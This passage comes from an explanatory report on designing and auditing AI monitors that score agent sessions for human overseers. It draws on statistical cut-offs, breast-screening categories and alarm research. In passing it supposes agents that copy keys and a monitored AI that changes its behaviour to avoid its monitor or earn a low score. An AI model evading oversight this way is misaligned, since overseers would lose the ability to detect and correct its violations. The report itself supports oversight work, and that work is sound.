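2. Software starts with a very high cut-off, such as 99.9%, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people in the cases above it.
3. From that count, it calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, with 90% confidence.
4. If the limit is at most 10%, the software lowers the cut-off and repeats the calculation. It stops when the limit rises above 10% and uses the last cut-off that passed.

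The third step provides a safety margin. If 200 cases are above the cut-off and the judge disagrees with people on 16 of them, the observed disagreement rate is 8%, but its upper limit is about 11%, so the cut-off fails. With 12 disagreements, the upper limit is just under 9%, and the cut-off passes. A cut-off chosen this way has at least a 90% chance of achieving the promised rate of agreement on new cases of the same kind.

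Jung and colleagues tested this against simpler rules on two sets of comparisons, running each test 1,000 times with different labelled cases. The table shows the share of comparisons the AI decided and the share of runs in which it reached the target agreement.

| Rule | Summaries (target 90%): decided | Runs on target | Chat answers (target 85%): decided | Runs on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
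| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 decides if its confidence is at least the target | 90% | 42% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Lowest cut-off that met the target on labelled cases, GPT-4 | 58% | 48% | 61% | 54% |
| Cut-offs with the safety margin, three judges in turn | 56% | 91% | 63% | 91% |

Taking the judge's confidence at face value almost never worked on the chat answers. Choosing a cut-off from labelled cases without a safety margin worked only about half the time, because the cut-off had often met the target on those cases by luck.

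The last method starts with a small, cheap model and passes a case to a stronger one only if the first isn't confident enough. To measure confidence, the team showed the judge examples of five people's preferences, one person at a time, and averaged the probabilities it gave. On one set of chat answers, this reduced GPT-4's calibration error from 22 percentage points to about 10. But it requires five runs per judge, which made the whole system cost almost three times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every comparison. With one run, the system cost a third less than GPT-4, decided 61% of the chat comparisons and still met the target in 90% of tests.

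The models are old, but the method can be used with newer ones because its guarantee comes from the labelled cases. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. The method still met its targets when the answers came from models that weren't in the labelled set, but an agent learning to avoid its monitor would be a bigger change.

People also disagreed more about the cases the system declined to decide. On average, 82% of people sided with the majority in those cases, compared with 90% in the cases it decided. Some escalated cases may therefore have no clear answer. Lail's method for choosing which cases to send to experts is one way to avoid escalating them.

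A monitor's cut-off on confidence in the verdict can be badly wrong even if the guarantee holds. Suppose a judge decides every case among the 100,000 sessions in which it is at least 90% confident. It clears the 400 sessions with a 10% chance of a violation, because it is 90% sure that each is harmless. Only the 80 sessions with a 50% chance go to a person. The judge's verdicts are right 99.9% of the time, yet it has cleared about 75 of the 134 expected violations. The company should set the cut-off on the likelihood of a violation, based on how bad a missed violation is compared with a wasted reading.

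The same statistical procedure can put an upper limit on the share of cleared sessions that contain a violation, but when violations are rare, people must check many sessions to get a useful limit. If they check 500 cleared sessions and find no violations, the upper limit is still about 0.5%, whereas the lowest category in the example averages 0.035%. Lowering the limit to 0.035% would take about 6,600 checked sessions with no violations.

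### Breast-imaging categories tied to actions

Radiologists already use a scheme that links probabilities to actions. BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, gives each finished examination a category. These are the main categories for mammograms in the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS Atlas* (2013):

| Category | Likelihood of cancer | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
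| 0: Incomplete | Not given | More imaging, or comparison with earlier images |
| 1: Negative; 2: Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3: Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up, usually after 6 months |
| 4A: Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B: Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
| 4C: High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5: Highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | Biopsy |

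The 2% boundary is an action threshold because it separates follow-up from biopsy. It implies that finding a cancer now instead of at follow-up is worth about 50 biopsies, though the atlas justifies follow-up with studies of its safety rather than this calculation.

The boundaries at 10% and 50% don't change the recommended action. The atlas expresses the hope that they will help patients and their doctors make informed decisions. This is a reasonable use of categories when the person deciding has their own downsides to weigh. A patient who dreads surgery may think differently about a 4% chance of cancer than about a 40% chance.

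Surgeons once considered operating without a biopsy on patients above the 95% boundary, but they now rarely do. The boundary remains because it affects what happens after the biopsy. If the sample from a category 5 lesion shows no cancer, the atlas recommends another biopsy, usually surgical. To see why, suppose a needle biopsy misses 2% of cancers (an invented figure). After a benign result, a lesion that had a 95% chance of being cancer still has a 28% chance, while one that started at 10% has only a 0.2% chance. A company that changes what its overseers do should likewise check whether each old boundary still affects a decision.

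Category 0 means the evidence is incomplete, so the atlas gives no probability for it. When radiologists use it while waiting for earlier images, the atlas requires a fully reliable tracking procedure that ensures a final assessment within 30 days. A monitor with a missing log could use a similar category and deadline. The atlas also advises against calling a finding "probably benign" (category 3) from a screening mammogram alone, because a full diagnostic examination should come first. Category 3 therefore requires good evidence as well as a low probability.

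The same band can call for different actions from different people. For suspicious findings, the Hong Kong Health Bureau's *Management of Mammography Results* recommends referral to a specialist, who then considers a biopsy.

The official probabilities don't always match the cancer rates doctors find. *Correlation Between BI-RADS 4 Subcategories and Histopathological Outcomes in Mexican Women* studied 173 patients and found cancer rates of about 7.5% in 4A, 40% in 4B and 85% in 4C, all within the official bands. *Are we ready to stratify BI-RADS 4 lesions* applied the categories to 419 lesions seen on MRI and found that 14.2% of those in 4A were cancer, above the official maximum of 10%. The 4A label understated those patients' risk, but the recommended biopsy was still right, because 14.2% is far above the 2% threshold for biopsy.

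The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS v2025 Manual* (2025) updates the scheme. Its summary of major revisions lists no change to the probability bands, but the manual adds the outcomes of category 3 assessments to the basic audit. An AI monitor's categories also need this kind of check over time.

### An AI score that decides how many radiologists look

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested categories based on an AI score. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram there. In the trial, software gave each examination in the AI group a score from 1 to 10, and the score determined how closely radiologists looked at it. The trial's first results, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported for about 40,000 women in that group, show how many cancers the radiologists found at each level:

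| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Per 1,000 women | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 | One radiologist |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 | One radiologist, with suspicious areas marked |
| 10, below the top level | 2,385 | 72 | 30 | Two radiologists, with marks |
| Top level (about 1%) | 490 | 136 | 278 | As above, and recall unless clearly a false alarm |

Every boundary here changes what happens to the woman's scan. The scores are easy to misread because they aren't probabilities. The developers set them so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score. Radiologists found cancer in only 7% of the women who scored 10, although a 10 sounds close to certain. Even at the top level, they found it in 28%. Showing these rates beside the scores would help a reader who doesn't know the system.

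The full trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the AI procedure or to standard double reading, in groups of almost equal size. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and didn't raise significantly more false alarms.

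Some of the additional cancers detected might never have caused harm, so the researchers also tracked cancers that appeared between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results, with 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial was designed to test whether the AI procedure was at most 20% worse, and the procedure passed that test. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the AI procedure and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a negative result.

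This is good evidence that a score can direct human attention without making results worse. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the categories, because radiologists in the AI group also saw the scores and the marks. The radiologists were mostly experienced, worked at one centre and used one AI system. An AI company would also find it harder to learn what its monitor missed, because missed cancers usually come to light eventually but a stolen key may not. Unlike a tumour, a monitored AI might also change its behaviour to get a low score.

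In MASAI, one radiologist still read even the scans with the lowest scores. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian proposal to go further, with the AI reading first and sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist. On past examinations, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The MASAI figures suggest a similar trade-off, since scores of 1–7 covered 76% of the women and 2.5% of the cancers found. The AI score alone can't determine whether to leave those scans unread, because that depends on what a radiologist's time is worth compared with an earlier diagnosis.

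A new action can also require a new threshold for people whom an earlier decision had cleared. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial of women with normal mammograms whom an AI system rated as high risk. Those who had an additional MRI scan had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure" of those who did not. Their AI scores were high enough to justify the MRI scan, even though their mammograms gave no reason to recall them.

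## How overseers respond to graded alerts and displayed confidence

A company can put its category boundaries at exactly the right thresholds and still get bad decisions if overseers don't act on the categories as planned. Alarm researchers have studied how people respond to imperfect warnings for decades, and newer experiments look at AI systems that display their confidence. These studies measure three outcomes:

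- Trust is what people think of the system, usually as a rating from 1 to 5.
- Reliance is what they do with its output, such as opening the sessions it flags and leaving the others alone.
- Decision quality is how well the resulting decisions turn out, counted in errors or costs.

An overseer may trust the monitor highly and rely on it heavily, opening every session it flags. Decision quality is still poor if half of the copied keys are in sessions the monitor didn't flag.

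### Why people ignore alarms

Designers usually set an alarm's threshold low, because a missed emergency seems worse than a false alarm. When emergencies are rare, most alarms are then false, and operators respond late or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, links this effect to the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true. In the experiments the paper cites, people became slow or dismissive when fewer than half of the alarms were true.

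Some people answer alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms are true, which is called probability matching. Others answer nearly all alarms or nearly none. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which the share of people who answered nearly every alarm rose from 8% to 90% as the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are true) rose from 50% to 90%. When fewer than 40% of alarms were true, many more people ignored nearly all of them.

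Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they are true, produces more errors than a fixed rule. Suppose 70% of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad. Someone who answers every alarm is wrong 30% of the time, while someone who answers a random 70% of them is wrong 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7).

Matching could be much more harmful with an AI monitor. In the example with 100,000 sessions, 400 each had a 10% chance of containing a violation. Most of those alerts were false, but reading each one was still worth 4 units on average after subtracting the effort of reading. An overseer who read only 10% of them would lose 1,440 units, over a fifth of the scheme's net gain.

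In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed a remedy called the likelihood alarm display, a graded alert whose levels show the operator how likely a real problem is. Operators who respond less to the lower levels would mostly be ignoring false alerts. In their experiment, people did a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal", with help from a simulated monitor. The researchers concluded that graded alerts can improve how people divide their attention and don't necessarily add to their mental load. Wickens and Colcombe report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that the graded alert in that experiment helped people judge the numbers when tracking was difficult, but didn't improve their tracking.

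### One, two or three alert colours

Wiczorek and colleagues tested graded alerts in 2014 on 44 master's students, who ran a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals while deciding which of 100 containers to repair. Thirty were faulty. For each container, an automatic check showed either a green light or an alert, and the student had five seconds to respond with no other information about the container.

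A correct order earned 1.5 points. Repairing a container with no fault and ignoring a faulty one each lost 2 points, so a repair was worthwhile if the chance of a fault was above 50%. The students first practised on 100 containers and heard a sound after each mistake. The researchers then told them how often each kind of alert was true.

The automatic check was equally accurate for everyone and raised 68 alerts. Each student saw one of three versions, which differed in the number of alert colours:

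| Version | Alert | Share true | Average number answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two colours | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three colours | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

The number of alerts students answered didn't differ significantly between the versions (38, 28 and 29), but students with more colours were better at choosing which ones to answer. Wrong decisions fell significantly with each added colour. Because students had only the colour to go on, the table implies about 35 wrong decisions on alerts with one colour, 22 with two and 18 with three. Ignoring every alert would have produced 29 wrong decisions, fewer than students made with one colour.

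Almost all of the measured improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. Misses didn't fall significantly, though the response rates imply a drop from about 13 to 9, which would be hard to detect with about 15 students per version. The students also completed no more orders with graded alerts than with a single alarm.

Both errors were equally bad in this plant, so fewer wrong decisions meant better decision quality, and the students were right to ignore the yellow alerts, which were true only 18% of the time. An overseer for whom a missed violation is 50 times as bad as a reading should answer all 68 alerts, including the yellow ones. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn to dismiss a level of alert that isn't worth answering, but not whether they will keep answering one that is usually false and still worth checking, as a monitor's middle category often requires.

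### Do people reduce three colours to two?

Wiczorek and colleagues were cautious about the benefit of the third colour. Students responded to most red and amber alerts but almost no yellow ones, as if the system had a single alarm with its threshold between yellow and amber. If they did treat it that way, the benefit came from a stricter threshold, and the extra colours were unnecessary.

Zirk and colleagues tested this with 60 students and the same simulated plant. They compared the three earlier versions with a strict single alarm, which turned red only for containers that would have been amber or red in the three-colour version. About 69% of its alarms were true. It showed green for about seven of the 30 faulty containers, compared with about one for each of the other versions.

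The students with the strict alarm answered almost every alarm and trusted every green light, and they all made the same number of errors of each kind. They missed significantly fewer faults than any other group, even though their alarm missed the most by design. They were also the best at telling faulty containers from sound ones. The students with three colours came second and did significantly better than those with the ordinary single alarm. Those with two colours did not do significantly better than the single-alarm group, unlike in the 2014 study.

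The students with three colours tended to simplify them. Ten of the 14 ignored nearly all yellow alerts, and half answered nearly all amber ones. But the other half treated amber as something between an alarm and a green light, so behaviour was less consistent with three colours than with the strict alarm.

Other research suggests that a clear recommendation can be better than detailed information. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) describes an experiment by Dreyfuss and Hoong in which people made better decisions with a binary signal, in effect a recommended action, than with the AI's full probability. The participants had no information that the AI lacked. These results support labels that name an action, such as "Read".

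But a monitor often can't copy the strict alarm. In the plant, most alarms were true, and the threshold was close to the point where a repair became worthwhile. When a missed violation is very harmful, most alarms at the action threshold will be false, and a stricter threshold will leave out sessions worth reading. Presenting those sessions as a reading list instead of a series of alarms might help. Radiologists in the MASAI trial read tens of thousands of low-scoring mammograms, although almost none showed cancer, because reading them was their job. None of these experiments tested replacing alarms with a reading list.

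Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, tested when extra alert levels stop helping. They gave 48 participants two, three or four levels, not counting "no alert". Participants made more correct decisions with three or four levels than with two, but four were no better than three. Three therefore seems a sensible maximum for tasks like this one, though the comparison didn't include a strict single alarm.

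### When operators can check for themselves

An overseer who sees a coloured alert can usually also open the session and check it. The pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's 2007 experiments could similarly check a traffic display, which showed other aircraft that might pass within 3 miles. Meanwhile, they used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, a rough substitute for flying. Automation warned them of likely conflicts. Sometimes it had only a "conflict" alert, and sometimes it also had a milder "traffic" alert for near misses and narrow conflicts. Wickens and Colcombe count silence as a level, so they describe this as a comparison of two levels with three.

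The additional alert level had no general benefit in either experiment, each with 12 student pilots. It didn't improve the pilots' ability to detect conflicts, and in the first experiment their tracking errors were about 7% larger with it. When tracking was difficult, the graded alert also slowed their responses in the first experiment and reduced their accuracy in the second. When tracking was easy in the first experiment, they responded slightly faster with it.

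The middle level may have failed to help because it covered only the hardest cases. In the first experiment, 10 of 21 "traffic" alerts were real conflicts, so pilots learned little from the alert except that they had to look. In the chemical plant, the colours separated containers that needed different responses. A monitor's "Medium" could easily have the same problem as "traffic" if designers use it for any case the monitor can't decide.

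Wickens and Colcombe also recommend a low alert threshold. This seems to conflict with Zirk's result, but both findings are consistent with people working well with an alarm that is right about 70% of the time. In their second experiment, Wickens and Colcombe lowered the threshold until false alarms outnumbered misses four to one. Because about half of all the aircraft were on a conflict course, roughly 70% of the alarms were still true, almost the same as for Zirk's strict alarm. Pilots detected conflicts much more accurately and tracked better than those in the first experiment. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their advice to systems where most alarms are false.

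Their study also distinguishes two kinds of reliance. False alarms make operators less likely to act when the alarm sounds, and misses make them less likely to leave the task alone while it is silent. Overseers who have seen a monitor miss violations may start opening unflagged sessions, and then the monitor no longer saves them much time.

### What "85% confident" means to people

A percentage gives finer information than a colour, but people disagree about what it measures. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about displayed confidence. Some thought it was the probability that the answer was correct, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was correct, or how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.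 Several switched between meanings during the interview.

An overseer who reads "85% confident" as "already checked" will check less than one who reads it as a 15% chance of error. A monitor can avoid much of this ambiguity by specifying the claim that the probability applies to, as in "7% chance that the agent copied the key".

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. It appeared alone or with one of five indicators:

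- a label saying high or low confidence
- the same information in a speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons with confident or cautious wording.

The indicators had small effects. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and of low-confidence answers at 3.62. Trust was slightly higher with labels than with percentages, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. The differences in trust between indicators disappeared after participants learned whether the answer was correct. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust fell by 1.4 points on average if the answer was wrong and rose by half a point if it was right.

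The effect unsurprisingly vanished once participants knew whether the answer was correct, since they could learn nothing more about it from the chatbot's confidence. The small effect before the answer was revealed is more relevant to overseers, who have to decide without knowing the truth. Even that result may understate what a good indicator can do. The researchers assigned high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, and each participant saw only one example, so nobody could learn whether 85% was a better sign than 30%.

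The experiment measured trust and impressions, but participants weren't asked to act on an answer, so it can't show whether the indicators changed reliance or improved decisions. Trust fell further after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones, which is a reason to be careful with high confidence numbers.

In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users, asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways to check an answer. People more often looked for information elsewhere or read the sources. An overseer will probably also want to see the log behind a monitor's number.

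### Accurate systems and unhelpful advice

People may trust a system too much when it gives them no clear sign of doubt. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares language models' own confidence with the confidence of people who read the models' answers and explanations. People's confidence had a much larger calibration error than the models' for every model and for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. The models' standard explanations didn't help people judge which answers were likely to be correct.

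Accurate verdicts don't guarantee better decisions. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a language model correctly identified 90% of false political headlines. Showing people its verdicts did not significantly improve their ability to tell true headlines from false ones, but fact checks written by people did. The model is old, but it was already accurate enough to have helped.

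### Confident accusations

People may resist a monitor's accusations, which are its most important reports, even when it reports high confidence. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written statements about events such as car accidents and operations were true. Each statement came with an AI judgment on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants answered on an identical slider. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers set its judgments to be correct 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

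People moved further from the AI's judgment when the AI was more confident, particularly when it called a statement a lie. With the accurate AI, they moved an average of 17 points towards "true" after it called a statement a lie, but only 3 points towards "lie" after it called a statement true.

Part of this pattern may come from the slider. Someone who always answers halfway between the AI's judgment and the midpoint accepts every verdict, but moves 22.5 points from an accusation at −45 and only 2.5 points from one at −5. Larger movements from confident judgments therefore don't necessarily mean that people rejected them. The slider is symmetrical, though, so it can't explain why people moved much further from accusations than from favourable judgments.

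The effect on decision quality is clearer. The accurate AI separated truths from lies with an AUROC of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. People who saw its judgments scored only 0.76, so they would have done much better by copying it. People who saw the inaccurate AI's judgments scored 0.57, not significantly better than that AI's 0.54. Even people who saw the accurate AI's judgments rated their own performance, on average, as slightly better than the AI's.

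Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their ability to detect lies and are reluctant to accuse someone. That reluctance may be weaker in an overseer who is judging a software agent. The experiment also didn't pay people for accuracy or tell them what would happen to someone they accused. Still, a monitor's confident report of a violation might not persuade an overseer who looked at the same session and saw nothing wrong.

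### Following correct answers and catching wrong ones

Good reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured the two separately in two experiments, one with visual pattern puzzles and one with logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 60% of questions. Participants saw its answer alone or with support such as an explanation or the AI's probability for each option.

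| Task and support | Accepted correct AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Final accuracy | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% | 3.95 |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% | 4.54 |
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | Not given |
| Logic, AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.45 |
| Logic, expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.80 |
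| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 4.00 |

Someone who always accepted the AI's answer would score 60%. On the logic questions, only people with the AI's explanations did better than that. People gave probabilities slightly higher trust ratings than expert explanations, though that difference could be chance, and they were less accurate with probabilities. On the puzzles, no difference in accuracy between the kinds of support was statistically significant.

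These results are far from conclusive, because each condition had only 20 people. The paper also reports identical test statistics for error correction and for accuracy on the logic questions, so one of them may be a copying mistake. Still, it is plausible that explanations help more when people can check them. A reader can compare each step of a logical argument with the question, but a written description of a visual pattern is harder to verify. This is a reason for a monitor to quote the suspicious command from the log rather than explain in general terms why the session looks bad.

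Explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their decisions. In a third experiment, 27 people answered each visual puzzle before seeing the AI's answer, again after seeing it, and once more after seeing an explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence didn't increase until they saw the explanation, so it was a poor guide to which part of the display had helped them.

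### Which AI assessments to show

Agarwal and colleagues studied how much of its assessment an AI should disclose to human fact-checkers, and which cases it should decide alone. People recruited online judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with access to web search. About 65% of the statements were true. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers corrected these estimates to match how often such statements were actually true.

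The researchers first estimated how often people were right at each displayed probability, using 1,501 participants who each judged 30 statements. They used the results to design several policies and then tested these on new participants:

| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide, knowing only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide after seeing the AI's exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
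| People decide after seeing one of three probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without it | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Showing people one of three values instead of the AI's exact probability had no measurable effect on the quality of their decisions. The three values, 24%, 57% and 81%, were the averages of the AI's probabilities below 40%, from 40% to 68%, and above 68%. This worked because, within each range, people's accuracy changed almost linearly with the displayed probability, so their accuracy when shown the average was about the same as their average accuracy when shown the exact probabilities.

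This is good evidence that a few well-chosen categories can be enough in a numerical display, but the experiment didn't test words or colours. Both kinds of error also counted equally, and false statements were common. A monitor with the same three groups would put nearly every session in the lowest one, including many worth reading.

People who saw the AI's probability were more accurate than the AI when it was uncertain, but less accurate when it was confident. When the AI displayed 57%, people were right about 64% of the time, compared with 57% for following the AI. When it displayed 81%, people were right about 79% of the time, compared with 81% for following the AI. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and to show people its probability otherwise.

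But showing the probability for those uncertain cases added only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from choosing the right cases for people to decide.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that people didn't follow confident assessments closely enough because they gave too much weight to their own judgment, though they gave about the right weight to the AI's probability. Of the statements people called definitely false, 29% were true. This helps reconcile the finding with the evidence that people overestimate language models, because an overseer can believe too many of a monitor's answers in general and still override it too often when its confidence is justified.

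People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a 50% probability. In theory, hiding some assessments could be better, because people would keep looking for themselves. In this study, the loss of effort was too small to outweigh the value of the information, but Agarwal and colleagues cite another study in which a more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40% and led to worse decisions overall.

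The best division of labour changes as models improve. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o's assessments with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, they estimated that people should decide a much smaller share of the statements, and that people and the AI together would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This estimate assumes that people respond to a given probability as they did in 2024.

### Students, lay users and trained overseers

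None of these experiments used overseers of AI agents. The participants were mostly students or people recruited online, who worked for a few hours at most on cases with little at stake. Overseers see the same monitor every day, can investigate a session and may be held responsible for a mistake. They might take a low-probability alert more seriously than a student who loses two points. In a similar task, power grid operators tolerated less risk than lay participants.

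The tendency to ignore alarms that are usually false probably carries over to real work, and it may be stronger there. In the plant experiments, 30% of the containers were faulty. Zirk and colleagues chose this high rate to get enough faults into a short session, and they note that real emergencies are usually much rarer. The exact response rates are much less likely to carry over, because they depend on the payoffs and instructions.

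Experience won't necessarily correct overconfidence. Loconte and colleagues cite research showing that police officers and other professionals are not much better than lay people at detecting lies, although people who use evidence-based methods can reach about 70% accuracy. This suggests that training overseers to check a session would help them more than years of reading alerts. Confusion over the word "confidence" should be easier to fix, because a company can define the number in one sentence and test whether its overseers understood it.

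In one respect, the students were better prepared than many overseers would be. During practice, they heard a sound after every mistake, including every missed fault, and they then learned exactly how often each colour of alert was correct. An overseer who doesn't read a session may never find out what it contained.

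## Checking that the categories keep their meaning

Labels that were accurate when a company introduced them may mean something different six months later. The agents may behave better, a new model may be doing the monitoring, or overseers may have formed their own idea of what "Read" means. The company can check for each of these changes, mostly by having people read sessions and record what they find.

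### Comparing each category with its observed rate

In the example with 100,000 sessions, the "Read and pause" category had an average probability of 59%. To check this, reviewers read 100 of its sessions and count the violations. Luck alone will move the count, typically by one standard error, which is

√(0.59 × 0.41 / 100) ≈ 0.05

or 5 percentage points. About 95% of samples fall within two standard errors, so any count from 49 to 69 is consistent with 59%. Halving the error would take 400 sessions.

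Reviewers should compare the observed rate with both the category's range and the monitor's average probability. "Read and pause" covers everything above 17%, so if the monitor's average probability were 60% and the observed rate were 30%, the rate would be inside the range but only half of what the monitor reported. Most overseers would still be right to pause, but one whose threshold for pausing was 50% would stop agents she should have left running.

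A company that checks three categories every month should also expect about two false warnings a year, because each result has a 5% chance of falling outside the 95% range by luck.

Breast-imaging audits show that the result can depend on how many cases are counted and which ones. *Are we ready to stratify BI-RADS 4 lesions* reports a cancer rate of 14.2% for category 4A, above the official maximum of 10%. That rate is based on 24 cancers in 169 lesions, and its 95% interval runs from 9.3% to 20.4%, so the true rate could just be within the band. *Correlation Between BI-RADS 4 Subcategories and Histopathological Outcomes in Mexican Women* reports one set of rates inside the official bands and another above them. The higher rates, 17.5% in 4A and 70% in 4B, are for 100 cases with complete imaging and pathology. A monitoring audit has the same weakness if reviewers can establish what happened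 only in sessions with complete logs.

A category's stated rate can also be right on average but wrong for groups within the category. In *Prediction for Breast Cancer in BI-RADS Category 4 Lesion*, a study from a Thai hospital, 30% of category 4B findings were cancer, which is within the official range of 10–50%. But the rate was 1 in 15 for patients aged 35 or under and 19 in 37 for those over 60. A company should therefore break its results down by agent, team and type of task where it has enough sessions. It also can't rely on another company's results, because rates for the same category can vary widely between studies. *Refining the assessment of BI-RADS 4 lesions on breast magnetic resonance imaging* cites a review of 18 studies in which the cancer rate for 4A ranged from 2.5% to 18.3%.

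### Sampling the sessions nobody flagged

Reviewers can find false alarms by reading flagged sessions, but the missed violations are in the lowest category, so they have to read a sample of that category too. The sample has to be random, because picking sessions that look odd would make the category's violation rate seem too high.

Misses can bias a result far more than false positives do. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an audit of labels that an AI had assigned to LinkedIn records. People checked 650 records and found 73 misses and 14 false positives. The misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias in the final result, with a wide interval (57% to 99%), so the audit's software recommended spending the next round of checks on unflagged records. After the researchers added a rule that caught many of the misses, the estimated share fell to 53%, and the software recommended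 checking both flagged and unflagged records.

Often reviewers will find no violations at all in the lowest category. This doesn't mean the rate is zero, but it does set a limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding nothing in n random sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so with 95% confidence the rate is below about 3/n. (The limits given earlier for cleared sessions used 90% confidence, for which the 3 becomes 2.3.)

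The rule assumes that the reader notices every violation. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) account for missed violations in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They built AI scanners that read records of agents taking tests and look for flaws in the tests, such as leaked answers. They calculate that ruling out a flaw rate of 5% takes 59 records with no flaws found if the reader catches every flaw, and 119 if the reader misses half. In general, n has to be about 3 divided by the product of the rate and the share of violations the reader catches.

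| Rate to rule out | Clean sessions, perfect reader | Clean sessions, reader who misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 120 |
| 2% | 150 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 |

At 10 minutes each, 3,000 sessions take 500 hours to read. Reviewers may find violations even if the scheme is working. At the expected rate of 0.035%, 3,000 sessions contain about one violation on average, so the chance of finding none is only 35%. If reviewers find one, the upper limit on the violation rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%.

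The monitor's probabilities can make the sample more efficient. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, divide cases into bands by the model's confidence, sample at random within each band, and weight each band's observed rate by its share of all cases. The sum of these weighted rates is correct on average even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, because it only determines each case's band.

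The number of cases read from each band greatly affects the error in an audit's accuracy estimate. In simulated audits that each checked 200 of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points when every band got the same number of checks and 2.5 points when checks were proportional to band size. Proportional checking did better because most answers were in a few bands.

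Proportional sampling is less suitable for rare violations. The most precise estimate comes from making the number of readings in each band proportional to

number of sessions × √(rate × (1 − rate))

The lowest category in the example consists of 97,000 sessions at 0.01% and 2,500 at 1%. By this formula, about a fifth of the readings should come from the 2,500, though they are only 2.5% of the category. With 1,000 readings, this allocation reduces the standard error of the estimated number of violations from almost 60 to almost 40. The expected number is 35, so even a well-planned sample of this size can only show whether the category contains several times that many.

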